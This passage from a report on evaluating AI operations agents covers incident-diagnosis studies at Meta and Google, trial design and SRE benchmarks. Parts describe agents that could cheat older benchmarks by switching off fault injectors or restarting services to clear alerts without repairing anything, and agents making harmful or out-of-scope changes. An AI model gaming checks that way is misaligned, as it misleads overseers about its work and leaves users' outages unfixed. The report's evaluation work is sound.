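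The specialised agents did worse because their designers had decided too much of the investigation in advance. In one incident, the important evidence was a log message about failing connections to the inventory service, which appeared 43 times before the incident and 609 times during it. The single model call cited this message and correctly identified the inventory service as the cause. One of the published agents picks from a set of written procedures and never reads the logs if the procedure it picks has no step for them. Another, mABC, has agents with different roles vote on the cause, and it was less accurate than a simple rule that looks for unusual metrics.

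Bi and colleagues designed the single-call system and had to rebuild three of the five published agents from their descriptions, so those agents may not have performed as well as they could. They also gave the single call a prepared summary while Codex could search the raw data, so the 12-point gain reflects both the loop and access to more data.

That difference may also explain why the two studies disagree. The agents Riddell and colleagues tested began with all the alerts, and their tools could add little beyond the map the baseline already had. A loop probably helps when the model is capable and there is more evidence to find. Neither study measured whether a better diagnosis would have ended an outage sooner.

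### Results from live incidents

Companies can measure that directly, but they rarely compare agents with unaided people. At Meta, fixed scripts already do much of the work of investigating incidents. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has run investigation playbooks written as code for five years. It performs about 50,000 analyses a day for more than 300 teams. Among one year's incidents that were serious enough for a formal review, those investigated with DrP took on average 20% less time to resolve than the rest.

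The two groups were not assigned at random. Teams are more likely to write a script for a fault they understand, and those faults may be quicker to fix anyway. Somani and colleagues therefore also compared eight teams with their own earlier records, which removes lasting differences between teams. Resolution times fell by 7% to 84%. But a team may decide to write scripts after an unusually bad few months, in which case its times would probably have fallen without them.

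The DrP results are still a useful baseline for judging agents. If scripts without a language model can shorten incidents by 20%, an agent that achieves the same improvement over unaided engineers has not justified its extra cost and risk.

Google has the best evidence that AI suggestions shorten incidents. In an A/B test that compared similar incidents with and without its Incident Hypothesis tool, the tool's suggestions cut mean time to mitigation (MTTM) by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report the number of incidents or the margin of error. Incident Hypothesis is closer to a RAG pipeline than to an agent, though it also builds on information that AI Alert's agents collect. The test supports giving engineers an early hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether an agent would produce a better one.

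Google's investigation dashboards reportedly reduced MTTM by roughly 44%, about four times as much, but that doesn't show they are four times as helpful. The figure covers only supported incidents, and product teams presumably built the dashboards' more than one hundred automated checks for the kinds of fault they know best. The dashboards also let engineers run repairs directly from playbooks, which could save time even if diagnosis were no faster. Google has not reported any effect on MTTM for AI Operator, which makes changes by itself.

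Meta reports the largest improvements from agents. Mitra (2026), in *Teaching AI to Fight Fires*, says that an investigation agent helped cut the median time from detection to mitigation by 60%, from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. The agent worked on more than 1,000 incidents in Meta's recommendation systems. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so the reduction also includes the effect of anything else Meta improved that year.

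Mitra also reports that the agent's top hypothesis matched a senior engineer's about 80% of the time, but its first hypothesis was correct only about 40% of the time. If both figures cover the same incidents, the agent and the engineer must have agreed on a wrong answer in at least 40% of them. Agreement with an expert is therefore a poor substitute for checking the actual cause.

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper that Mitra co-authored, has a comparison group. It describes a multi-agent system in which a lead agent directs several worker agents, and people make all the changes. When engineers used Diviner, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter. Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta scored. Half of its investigations produced a first useful hypothesis within seven minutes.

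The comparison is observational, so the two groups of incidents may also have differed in other ways that affect how long they last. Ghosh and colleagues found that median mitigation times at Meta vary more than tenfold by cause. Suppose that reverting a bad configuration takes one hour and repairing data takes ten, with or without the agent. If engineers use the agent mostly for configuration faults, the incidents in which they use it could be shorter on average even though it saves no time.

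| Group | Configuration faults (1 hour) | Data repairs (10 hours) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 80% | 20% | 2.8 hours |
| Without the agent | 40% | 60% | 6.4 hours |

In this example, the agent appears to shorten incidents by 56% even though it shortened none of them. There is no evidence that Meta's groups differed this much, and Ghosh and colleagues claim only an association. But the example shows why a 52% difference between groups is weaker evidence than a 10% difference in a randomised test.

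The engineers' estimated work before mitigation fell by only about 15%. Perhaps incidents used to wait hours for the right expert and Diviner shortened the wait, or perhaps the incidents with Diviner were easier to resolve. Either way, a company that halves the length of its incidents may not halve its engineers' work.

Comparing Diviner with Meta's older tools is also difficult. In 2024, Meta reported that a non-agentic system, which retrieved recent changes and had a model rank them, found the root cause with 42% accuracy at the start of an investigation. That figure is for changes to Meta's web code, while Diviner's 45%, from two years later, is for Meta's recommendation systems, so the difference doesn't show how much the agents added. Meta would have to run both systems on the same incidents to find out.

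In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations to show that mean repair and mitigation times are poor measures of whether a change helped. Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for* quotes the results for three companies. The average repair time seemed to get worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the runs, even though the simulated improvement always worked. A few very long incidents can skew the average enough to hide a real improvement or suggest a false one.

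### A comparison that would isolate the agent

None of these studies combines random assignment, live incidents and a baseline that differs only in the agent loop. A company could do so with four groups of incidents:

1. Engineers use their normal dashboards and scripts.
2. A program also collects evidence, and one model call interprets it.
3. The same model works as an agent, with access to the same data.
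4. Several agents that use this model share the work under an orchestrator.

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show what the model call and its evidence add. Comparing 2 and 3 would show what the agent loop adds, and comparing 3 and 4 would show what dividing the work adds. Every group should have the same tools for making changes and the same approval rules. If only the agent could roll back the checkout without waiting for approval, the test would partly measure the effect of skipping approval.

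The three groups that use a model should also have the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* equalised reasoning tokens, but tokens can be a poor measure of cost. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a single agent used more tokens than a multi-agent system but cost about half as much and was about three times faster. Much of its input was cached text, which the provider had already processed and charged less for. A limit in dollars and minutes would be fairer. The single-call group could use its remaining money to run the model several times and compare the answers.

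A program should assign each incident to a group at random when the alert arrives, before anyone knows how difficult it is. If one fault raises ten alerts, they should all go to the same group. The analysis should keep every incident in its assigned group, even if the engineer ignored the agent. Otherwise, the agent's group could lose the incidents in which the agent's advice was useless.

Engineers will also learn from the agent. If they learn from it on Monday that version 2.8 holds database connections too long, they may solve Tuesday's incident without it, and the baseline will look better than it should. Assigning each whole team to one group reduces this problem but requires more data.

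The company should measure both how long each incident lasts and how much time people spend on it. That includes time spent reading and correcting the agent's diagnosis, approving its actions and repairing any damage. It should also include upkeep. At Meta, engineers refine the agent's instructions after each investigation, and a measurement that stops at mitigation would leave out that work.

The number of incidents needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose incident lengths vary so much that about two-thirds fall between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median, which corresponds to a standard deviation of σ = 1 on a logarithmic scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

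n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

incidents, where δ is the change in the logarithm of the length. Halving the length of incidents takes about 33 incidents per group to detect, a 20% reduction takes about 315, and a 10% reduction takes about 1,400. A company with 100 incidents a year would need 28 years to detect the 10% improvement with just two groups. Google can run such a test, but most companies can only hope to detect large effects.

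Harmful actions are even harder to measure because they should be rare. Suppose an agent shortens outages by ten minutes on average, which is worth $1,000 per incident, but adds a 0.5% chance per incident of an accident that costs $200,000. The expected cost of accidents is also $1,000 per incident, which cancels the benefit. A trial with 100 incidents would have a 61% chance of including no such accident, so the agent would probably look like a clear success.

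A trial would need about 2,300 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent raises the rate of harmful actions from 1% to 2% of incidents. Few companies have that many incidents, so most should also count harmful proposals that a reviewer or an automatic check stopped. These proposals are probably more common than accidents, and counting them lets a company discover a dangerous agent before it causes an accident.

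## Benchmarks of diagnosis and repair

Most companies have too few live incidents to measure an agent's effect on them, so much of the evidence comes from benchmarks. In a benchmark, researchers break a test system and score how well an agent responds. They know the right answer because they caused the fault, and they can repeat the fault for every agent. No real service is at risk, but the test system is smaller and tidier than a production system.

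### How a live benchmark works

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, describe a benchmark of 90 problems on running applications. One problem uses a demonstration online shop:

1. A program starts the shop on a Kubernetes cluster and sends it simulated customers.
2. It removes the setting that tells the shop's front end where to find the shopping-cart service, so requests to the cart fail.
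3. The agent gets tools for querying metrics, logs and traces. It can also run Kubernetes commands, including ones that change the system.
4. The agent submits a diagnosis in ordinary language, and a language model grades it against the known cause.
5. The agent repairs the shop and reports that it has finished. A program then checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy, for example by measuring how many customer requests succeed.

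In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex examined traces of the failing cart requests, found the missing setting and restored it. STRATUS, the multi-agent system with an undo agent, found a low memory limit on another service and raised it, but never examined the front end.

The grader answers nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault is, what kind of fault it is and how far it extends. A diagnosis needs seven of the nine points to pass. One that correctly names the front end but wrongly blames a memory shortage would probably lose all three points for the kind of fault and fail.

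The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also powers two of the tested systems, so its grades could be biased towards their answers. However, on a sample of 100 diagnoses, its grades matched a human expert's 95% of the time, so they seem reliable enough for comparing agents.

SREGym follows two live benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which some of the same researchers helped build. AIOpsLab scores detecting, locating, explaining and repairing the fault in each incident as separate tasks. ITBench has the agent respond to alerts. Clark and colleagues criticise both for using mostly single faults in otherwise quiet systems.

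The older benchmarks were also easier to cheat. Their fault-injecting programs run where an agent can find them and switch them off. In six of ITBench's 36 SRE scenarios, the fault comes from a chaos-engineering tool, which disturbs a system to test its resilience, so the only way to end the fault is to stop the tool. SREGym hides its fault injector from the agent and checks the state of the system instead of the alert. Checking the state would also catch the restarts that cleared alerts in eight ITBench problems without repairing anything.

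### Noise and compound failures

A real system often has several harmless problems at the same time as the fault that matters. SREGym imitates this with noise, meaning brief disturbances that end by themselves, such as a restart of an unrelated program or a few lost network packets. When researchers turn noise on, the benchmark adds two random disturbances every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes.

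Some problems also combine several faults or spread one fault across several components:

- **Concurrent failures** have independent causes. In one problem, a wrong network port stops users' requests, while a separate error keeps a monitoring service from starting. The agent should deal with the port first because only that fault affects users.
- **Correlated failures** hit several components at once because the components share a cause. The agent has to trace them all back to it.
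- **Metastable failures** keep themselves going after the event that started them has ended.

One metastable problem uses a hotel-booking application that receives 3,000 requests per second. Each service waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer before retrying, up to 30 times. A short burst of load on the processors makes every request late, so every service retries at once. The retries, which can raise the total to as many as 93,000 attempts per second, keep the application overloaded after the burst ends. Nothing crashes, so no component is obviously broken.

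### Results by agent and type of fault

Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem. "Both" means a correct diagnosis and a successful repair in the same run. In each cell, the first figure is without noise and the second is with it.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
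| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. It also cut STRATUS's repair rate with Sonnet by 17 percentage points. Clark and colleagues found that STRATUS often ran out of time in noisy runs.

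The first two rows roughly compare Claude Code, a general coding agent, with STRATUS, a multi-agent system designed for operations, using the same model. Claude Code solved more problems completely, especially with noise. STRATUS made slightly more successful repairs without noise and used about half as many tokens. The systems also differ in their tools, prompts and ability to undo changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work among agents. However, SREGym and STRATUS share several authors, who had no obvious reason to bias the comparison against STRATUS.

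The type of fault mattered more than the choice between these agents. The next table gives the share of runs without noise that had both a correct diagnosis and a successful repair.

| Agent and model | Problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench (34) | New problems of similar kinds (43) | New kinds of failure (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
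| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The last column is based on only 13 problems. Claude Code's score there rose to 48.7% when the researchers added noise, which is hard to explain except by chance. Even so, every agent scored much lower on new kinds of failure than on familiar ones.

In one of the new problems, a faulty disk sometimes returns errors when a database reads from it. STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex each attempted the problem three times and never identified the disk as the cause. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application, and none suggested the standard checks for a failing disk.

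The agents also tended to settle on the first plausible problem they found. In another test, someone had changed a database's password, so a service that needed the database kept crashing. Agents often blamed a low memory limit, even after seeing that the service could reach the database but could not log in. One agent mentioned the password several times and still blamed the memory limit. An engineer who read only its final diagnosis would have no reason to look at the password.

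### Repairing a service after a wrong diagnosis

An agent can restore a service without correctly diagnosing the fault. Suppose version 2.8 of a checkout service holds database connections for too long, but the agent diagnoses a memory leak. It rolls the service back to version 2.7, and pages load normally again because the rollback undid every change in the release.

Suppose the agent responds to the hypothetical connection leak by raising the checkout's memory limit. Kubernetes restarts the checkout's processes to apply the new limit, which frees the connections they were holding. Pages load quickly for an hour, and then the connections run out again. A benchmark that measured only page speed right after the change would count this as a repair. SREGym should reject it because it also checks for the original fault.

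In SREGym's tests, agents with a wrong diagnosis still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of cases. Agents with a correct diagnosis succeeded in 68% to 89%. For STRATUS with Sonnet and no noise, repairs after a wrong diagnosis made up

(78.5 − 54.8) / 78.5 ≈ 30%

of all its successful repairs.

Some of these agents applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom, while others tried something else when the fault persisted. STRATUS averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Extra attempts do not lower the benchmark score.

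In metastable failures, no agent worked out how the two causes, a bad setting in the application and a limit on its computing resources, combined to keep the system overloaded. Agents still sometimes fixed the setting and restarted the services, which cleared the backlog of retries. This was a good mitigation, but if the resource limit stayed in place, the application still had too little spare capacity for the next surge.

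A repair score alone therefore overstates how well an agent understands incidents, and the agent can resolve more of them than its diagnosis score suggests. If an engineer has to approve each repair, a wrong explanation can also lead them to reject an action that would have worked.

### Benchmarks that test only diagnosis

Other benchmarks test only diagnosis. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) adapts ITBench to compare models. It has 59 tasks, 19 of which are secret to keep developers from training on them. Each task is a snapshot of a Kubernetes incident, with alerts, events, logs, metrics, traces and a map of the application. The model searches these files with shell commands for up to 100 turns, then lists the components that caused the incident.

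The score for a task is the share of the listed components that are real causes, but only if the list includes every real cause. Otherwise it is zero. If a faulty network rule is the only cause, then

- naming only the network rule scores 1,
- naming the rule and one innocent service scores 0.5, and
- naming only the innocent service scores 0.

If there are two causes and the model finds one, it also scores 0. These were the average scores in May 2026:

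| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 42% |
| GLM-5.1 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30% |

With 59 tasks, the margin of error on each score could be as much as 13 percentage points either way, so the order of the top few models means little. Longer investigations did not give better answers. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and often listed extra components, including the chaos-engineering tools that had caused some of the faults. A model loses points for naming such a tool, even though it has correctly worked out what happened in the test.

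*ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, is harder. Its 1,079 tasks use an online shop made of 19 services, which ran for six days and produced more than 50 gigabytes of monitoring data. Agents can query the data through the same tools that engineers use and can read the shop's source code. Some incident reports name the failing service, while others say only that "users are reporting site issues". Some incidents have several faults, and some reports arrive many hours after the fault began.

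The strongest of five leading models found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents at medium difficulty. On the hardest tasks, which started with only a vague report, the best result was 10%. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of investigations. Taking away the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, which suggests that a company that tests an agent with monitoring data alone may underestimate it.

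ARFBench, whose developers include the monitoring company Datadog, asks multiple-choice questions about incident data. The best model answered 62.7% correctly, compared with 72.7% for human experts. An ideal combination, which counts a question as correct if either the model or the expert got it right, would reach 87.2%. If their errors were completely independent, the figure would be

1 − 0.373 × 0.273 ≈ 89.8%.

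The model and the experts therefore mostly got different questions wrong, which is encouraging for companies that have engineers check an agent's diagnosis. But reaching 87.2% in practice would require someone who always knew whether to believe the model or the experts, and the studies of human approvers give little reason to expect that.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Benchmark | Task | Evidence | Needed for full credit | Best score |
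|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | Diagnose and repair | Live system | Correct diagnosis and working repair | 60.7% |
| ITBench-AA | Diagnose | Snapshot | Every cause and nothing else | 47% |
| ORCA-Bench | Diagnose | Monitoring data and source code | Every cause | 25.3% (medium), 10% (hardest) |
| ARFBench | Answer questions | Incident data | The right option | 62.7% |

These scores are not directly comparable. Multiple-choice questions are easier, partly because a guess can be right. A random guess among four options is correct 25% of the time, which is as often as ORCA-Bench's strongest model found all the causes at medium difficulty. An open investigation of 19 services has far more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question.

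An agent's performance also depends on how specific the initial report is. An agent given "checkout pages have taken three seconds to load since 14:00" knows where and when to look, while one given "users are reporting site issues" must first find out which service is failing. An operations agent may therefore do much better than ORCA-Bench's hardest tasks suggest if it starts from a precise alert, but perhaps not if it starts from a customer complaint.

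The same agent can get different results under different scoring rules. An agent that finds one of two causes in every incident would score 50% under partial credit and zero on ITBench-AA. Partial credit is useful for judging agents that assist engineers, since finding even one cause can save an engineer time. If an agent acts alone, fixing only one cause may leave users without service, so the stricter rule is useful there.

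Clark and colleagues argue that snapshots also leave out much of the skill a benchmark should measure, because the agent can't try something and watch how the system responds. That is a good reason to test repairs on live systems. Snapshots are still useful for comparing models on diagnosis alone, because every model gets the same evidence.

Some of the benchmark developers have a commercial interest in the results. Traversal, which helped build ORCA-Bench, sells an operations agent, and its summary concludes that good diagnosis needs purpose-built infrastructure as well as better models. IBM is a co-author of ITBench-AA. SREGym was developed entirely by university researchers, although Anthropic and Cohere programmes helped fund it. A benchmark on which general models do badly is useful to a company selling a more specialised product, though this does not make the scores wrong.

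### Scores for newer systems

The SREGym and ITBench-AA results above come from older models, so they probably understate what current agents can do. In October 2026, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that their company's operations agent had diagnosed and repaired 100% of the SREGym problems it was given. The chart of this result is labelled SREGym-Lite, which appears to be a subset of SREGym's 90 problems.

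Some faults in the smaller set are easy enough to diagnose without an agent. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary program collected evidence about 21 SREGym-Lite faults, and Jev, a system that can only choose among options it is given, picked the likely cause and the supporting observations. Of 105 diagnoses, 80 (76.2%) passed, with a median time of 14.6 seconds. Jev made no repairs, so its score is not directly comparable with Devin's, but it is a useful non-agentic baseline because an agent that scored 80% on the same diagnoses would add little.

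A perfect score on a small benchmark also doesn't rule out failures. If Devin attempted 21 problems once each, its true failure rate on such problems could still be as high as 13% at 95% confidence. Rachleff and colleagues also report that Devin handled 50% of incidents from beginning to end at AngelList, one of their customers. That figure is a better guide than 100% to what a new customer might see, although it also comes from the vendor.

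Datadog has trained a model, Scout, specifically to investigate incidents. *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026) reports the company's claims that Scout matches GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on Datadog's own test scenarios at between a third and an eighth of the cost, and is competitive with leading models on SREGym. Cheaper investigations would let companies examine more alerts, but would not by themselves justify letting the agent make changes.

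### Harmful actions, consistency and asking for help

SREGym records success, time and tokens, and checks the system only after the agent has finished. If an agent deletes a cache, makes the outage worse, fails to undo the deletion and then finds the right repair, its main scores would be the same as those of an agent that made the right repair first, except for the longer time. ITBench-AA and ORCA-Bench can't measure harmful changes or failed rollbacks, because their agents only diagnose.

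Bilal and colleagues propose judging the whole workflow instead. They list eight kinds of measure, most of which researchers have used, though rarely together.

| Proposed measure | Examples of use |
|---|---|
| Quality of evidence | Google's nightly evaluation grades an agent's reasoning and tool calls |
| Tool use | SREGym counts read and write commands but does not score them |
| Compliance with policies and invariants | SRE-Marathon counts forbidden and out-of-scope actions; Incident-Arena checks scope and protected data |
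| Staged execution | None of the benchmarks described here |
| Recovery | SREGym and Incident-Arena check whether the repaired system works |
| Calibration | PACE-LM tests confidence in diagnoses of cloud incidents |
| Cost | SREGym reports tokens; ITBench-AA reports dollars |
| Human intervention | Meta estimated engineers' work with and without Diviner, but none of these benchmarks scores it |

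Consistency needs its own measure. SREGym and ITBench-AA both repeat each task three times but lead with the average. Claude Code's 60.7% could mean that it solves the same 61% of problems every time and never solves the rest. It could also mean that it has a 61% chance on every problem, in which case it would solve a given problem three times in a row only

0.607³ ≈ 22%

of the time. The difference matters for autonomy. A company could let the first kind of agent act alone on the problems it always solves, but the second kind would have no such problems. An earlier version of the SREGym paper does show how many of the three runs succeeded on each problem, which is more useful for this purpose than the average.

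ORCA-Bench has one test of restraint: some of its tasks contain no fault, and the correct answer is that nothing is wrong. An agent that always reports a fault would fail these tasks, and with write access it might try to repair a checkout that was already working.

None of the headline scores rewards an agent for recognising that it should call an engineer. ITBench-AA gives zero for a wrong list and zero for missing the cause, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Suppose two agents each handle 100 incidents:

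| Agent | Repairs | Hands over to an engineer | Makes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 20 |

B has the higher success rate, 80% to 75%. But suppose a successful repair earns one point, a handover earns nothing and a harmful repair loses *k* points. Per 100 incidents, A then scores 75 − 5*k* and B scores 80 − 20*k*, so A is better whenever *k* is above one third. Most companies would surely set *k* higher than that, because a harmful repair makes an outage worse, so they should prefer A despite its lower success rate.

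### What the scores say about autonomy

The diagnosis scores support letting read-only agents investigate, with more caution when reports are vague or faults are unfamiliar. Early hypotheses that are right half the time can be useful to an engineer who checks them.

The repair scores support much weaker conclusions. Even if an agent solved all 90 SREGym problems, that would show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on similar problems was below about 3.3%. The evidence about any one kind of repair is much weaker, because the 90 problems require many different kinds. Clark and colleagues call a high score "necessary but not sufficient evidence" that production access is safe. Their largest application has 40 services, while large companies run thousands.

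The uneven results also make it hard to set the limits of an agent's authority. Limiting which actions the agent may take seems safer than limiting which kinds of failure it may repair, since a program can check an action without knowing what caused the incident. A company might reasonably let an agent repair familiar configuration errors and require it to hand over hardware and metastable failures, but the agent would have to recognise which kind it was facing. In the disk problem, all nine runs mistook a hardware fault for something else, so a rule based on the agent's own diagnosis would have let it proceed.
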